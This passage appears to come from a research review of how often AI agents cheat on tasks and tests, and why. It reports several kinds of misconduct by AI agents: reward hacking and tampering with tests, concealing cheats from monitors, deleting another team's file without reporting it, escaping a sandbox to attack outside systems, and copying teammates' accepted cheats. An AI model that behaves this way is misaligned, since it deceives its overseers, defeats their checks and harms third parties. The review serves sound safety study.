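OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, but the estimates are imprecise. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its exact rank doesn't mean much. The gap between 4 and 60 per cent is far too large for this imprecision to explain.

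Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly, to include crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This was careless and possibly dangerous, but not obviously an attempt to fool a scorer. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

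Cheating is also hard to count, because human inspectors and AI judges can both miss a cheat or see one that isn't there. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds to each task a shortcut that leaves a detectable trace, so a program can count how often models take it. The count leaves out any shortcuts that weren't deliberately built in.

### Is cheating becoming rarer?

The rates of 88 per cent in 2025 and 0.8 per cent in 2026 come from different tests, so the drop is little evidence of progress. Only comparisons within one test are of much use.

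Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* tested for covert actions, a related kind of misbehaviour, in 24 environments and found them about half as often in GPT-5 as in the earlier o3. But METR later found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other publicly released model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR could not say how capable the model was, because its estimate of the length of task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators treated the cheating.

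*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, September 2026) reported another increase, finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside a hacking test more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had another AI system simulate the test's whole setting, including the outside world, so that nothing real could be harmed. It also switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

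| Test | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, covert actions | o3: 5.12% | GPT-5: 2.46% |
| AISI, cybersecurity tests | GPT-5.4: 14.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% |
| METR, software tasks | Lower | GPT-5.6 Sol: highest so far |
| AISI, simulated attacks | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: lower | GPT-6 Astra: higher |
| Gray Swan, ordinary tasks | Claude Opus 5: 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
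| Gray Swan, ordinary tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini 4 models: 8.0% to 19.5% |

Cheating by released models shows no steady trend. The best models at the end of 2026 cheat rarely on ordinary tasks, and at two companies newer models cheat less than older ones. In hacking tests, cheating has stayed level or increased. These tests reward a model for breaking into systems, so it has to tell permitted break-ins from forbidden ones, and a good record on office work may be a poor predictor of how well it does that.

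It is also unclear why the newer models improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, the rates would be weaker evidence of how the models behave outside tests. This is hard to settle. Apollo Research noticed that GPT-5's awareness of being tested correlated with its good behaviour, but later decided that the correlation was not clear evidence that one depended on the other.

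Training can also hide cheating instead of removing it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues reduced models' reward when a monitor detected cheating in their reasoning. The models kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

### How one cheat leads to others

The rates so far describe agents working alone, but agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads between them. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

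Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade special cases for the tests, and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent wrote special cases anyway.

In teams, agents could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when this file was empty, 33 per cent cheated. The team instructions contained an extra sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it for team agents, 4 of 68 did, so the presence of other agents was not the cause.

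In later rounds, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The problems themselves could explain some of this difference, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat will probably lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the file and varied nothing else. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

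Vaid considers two explanations for the copying, and both seem to be partly right. Agents may treat the accepted cheat as permission, or they may simply learn from it a method that works. Permission alone would not explain why agents cheated after seeing rejected cheats. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. But the label also made a difference, since copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

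Warnings from an honest teammate could reduce cheating. In one experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater. This fell to 12 with one warning in the team chat, and to 2 with two warnings. Warnings were much less effective when they came after the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, with 82 per cent of agents still cheating.

Cheating also spread from one planted cheater through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated grew from 11 to 30 per cent over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

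None of this changed the models' parameters, and the effect did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

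These results make it hard to give a model a single cheating rate, because the same network cheated 7 per cent or 94 per cent of the time depending on a few lines of text. The results may not hold for other work, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The ranking of models may not hold either. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

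### Incidents and user reports

Some cheating has affected systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to trick the automatic scorer. This is an especially clear case of agents pursuing a score instead of the task it was meant to measure.

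AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test later that month in which agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do. Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper's count of 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two challenges. The attacks failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. In another case, AISI had accidentally made a test impossible to solve, and one model responded by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

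These incidents show that models will sometimes go to great lengths to complete a test. They are weak evidence of how often models do this in ordinary use, because the agents were told to hack something and often had fewer safeguards than the models customers use.

For ordinary use, the largest source is a public collection of complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents that users reported, drawn from places such as GitHub, where programmers share code, and the discussion site Hacker News. A language model sorted them into categories, and a report can belong to more than one:

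| Label | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy | 9.1% |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% |
| Faking a metric | 2.4% |
| Tampering with tests | 1.2% |

The last three categories cover less than 10 per cent of the reports, even if they never overlap. Most of the incidents did little damage. The collection classifies the harm as negligible in 40.7 per cent of reports and minor in 38.1 per cent, but severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4 per cent (121 reports).

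We can't turn these shares into rates, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. The people who post are also self-selected, and many are programmers. Reward hacking is probably under-reported compared with destructive actions, because users will notice vanished files and may complain, but may never find out that an agent wrote a special case for a test. A model assigned the labels, and the collection keeps only those it assigned with high confidence.

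The mix is still informative despite these faults. An overeager agent does more than the user asked for, such as rewriting files it should have left alone. This could reflect a proxy goal, even though it doesn't look like gaming a score. If most training tasks reward an agent for finishing and few penalise it for going too far, "get it done" and "get it done within the limits the user would want" earn the same reward. As with InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store, we would have to see the training tasks to know whether the model had learned a proxy goal.

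### Consistent errors and random ones

Perhaps many of these failures serve no goal at all. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a paper from Anthropic's research fellowship led by Alexander Hägele, tests this idea by separating a model's systematic errors from its random ones. The method is to give a model the same task many times. If the right answer is y and the model's answer on a given run is a, then

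average of (a − y)² = (average of a − y)² + variance of a

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far off the model is on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much its answers vary from run to run. The paper calls the variance's share of the total error the model's incoherence. If the share is 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, as we would expect if it were competently pursuing a wrong goal. When the share is close to 1, its mistakes have no consistent direction.

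The same formula works for cheating if we score a run as 1 when the model cheats and 0 when it doesn't. For a model that cheats with probability p on some task, the total error is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence is 1 − p. Two models could both average a 4 per cent cheating rate over Gray Swan's 25 scenarios but have very different incoherence. If one always cheats in a single scenario and never in the others, its incoherence is 0. If the other cheats in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario, its incoherence is 0.96. A developer would want to know which of these models it had, but couldn't find out from the average rate alone.

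Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of models' errors grew as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several settings larger models had a larger random share of errors than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They think this makes a coherent plot less likely, and so makes reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important to study.

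This result does challenge the idea that proxies are the typical failure, but the measure can mislead. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error drops by three-quarters, but incoherence doubles from 25 to 50 per cent.

An agent with a consistent aim can also behave inconsistently. If it always wants a high score, it will cheat on the runs in which it happens to find a loophole and work honestly on the others. Something like this may happen in o3. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* reports that o3 cheated more often when it had looked at the environment's source code early in a run. Cheating was more common when the researchers replayed runs from just after that step than when they replayed them from just before it, where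 the model could choose differently. Part of the randomness in whether o3 cheated therefore came from an early choice about where to look, but we can't infer from this whether its aims were also random.

Incoherence also depends on the situation. If we treat all of Vaid's problems as alike, gpt-5.6-luna has an incoherence of 0.93 when it works alone and 0.06 after it has seen an accepted cheat. A model can fail at random in one setting and almost every time in another, and a developer who tested only the first would expect occasional accidents.

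### One cheat, several explanations

A released model that writes a special case to pass a faulty test may be following a learned proxy, seeking reward or acting out of habit. The same explanations were possible in the laboratory experiments. The model may also have misunderstood what the user wanted.

Misunderstanding explains some cases but not most. METR found that models knew users would object. Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, then added a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, so many models responded to the instructions. But eight of the 22 still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more often when given a prompt against cheating.

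Under the stricter prompts, the models also shifted from cheating by searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure. If they simply had a habit of looking answers up, it should have stopped without another form of cheating replacing it. The switch suggests that the models were pursuing the result, though a model that obeys the exact wording of a ban and ignores its purpose would behave in the same way.

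The models' own accounts are inconclusive. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they said it was wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their reasoning. In some runs, a model considered whether a step would count as cheating and then took it, which suggests that the cheating in those runs was not an unthinking habit.

None of the explanations fits Vaid's agents neatly. A reward-seeker should cheat more once it learns that passing the visible tests is enough, and the agents did. But a reward-seeker has much less reason to copy code that a reviewer has just rejected, and a third of the agents did that too. Many cited the earlier acceptance as their reason for copying, which sounds more like a mistaken belief about what the rules allow. But written reasoning can leave out the real causes of behaviour, so Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed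 the labels.

AISI found that cheating did not track capability, and it suspects that differences between models depend more on how developers train and align them. Consistent with this, Apollo Research found that a version of GPT-5 trained only to be helpful took covert actions 28.36 per cent of the time, more than 11 times as often as the released version. NIST, the US standards institute, warns evaluators that models may have had chances to learn reward hacking during training.

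A model may cheat on coding tasks because its reward taught it to, or because it misgeneralised from a correct reward. Which explanation is right depends on whether the developer's training tests were ever wrong. Outsiders usually can't tell, because the code looks the same in both cases and developers seldom publish the training tasks.
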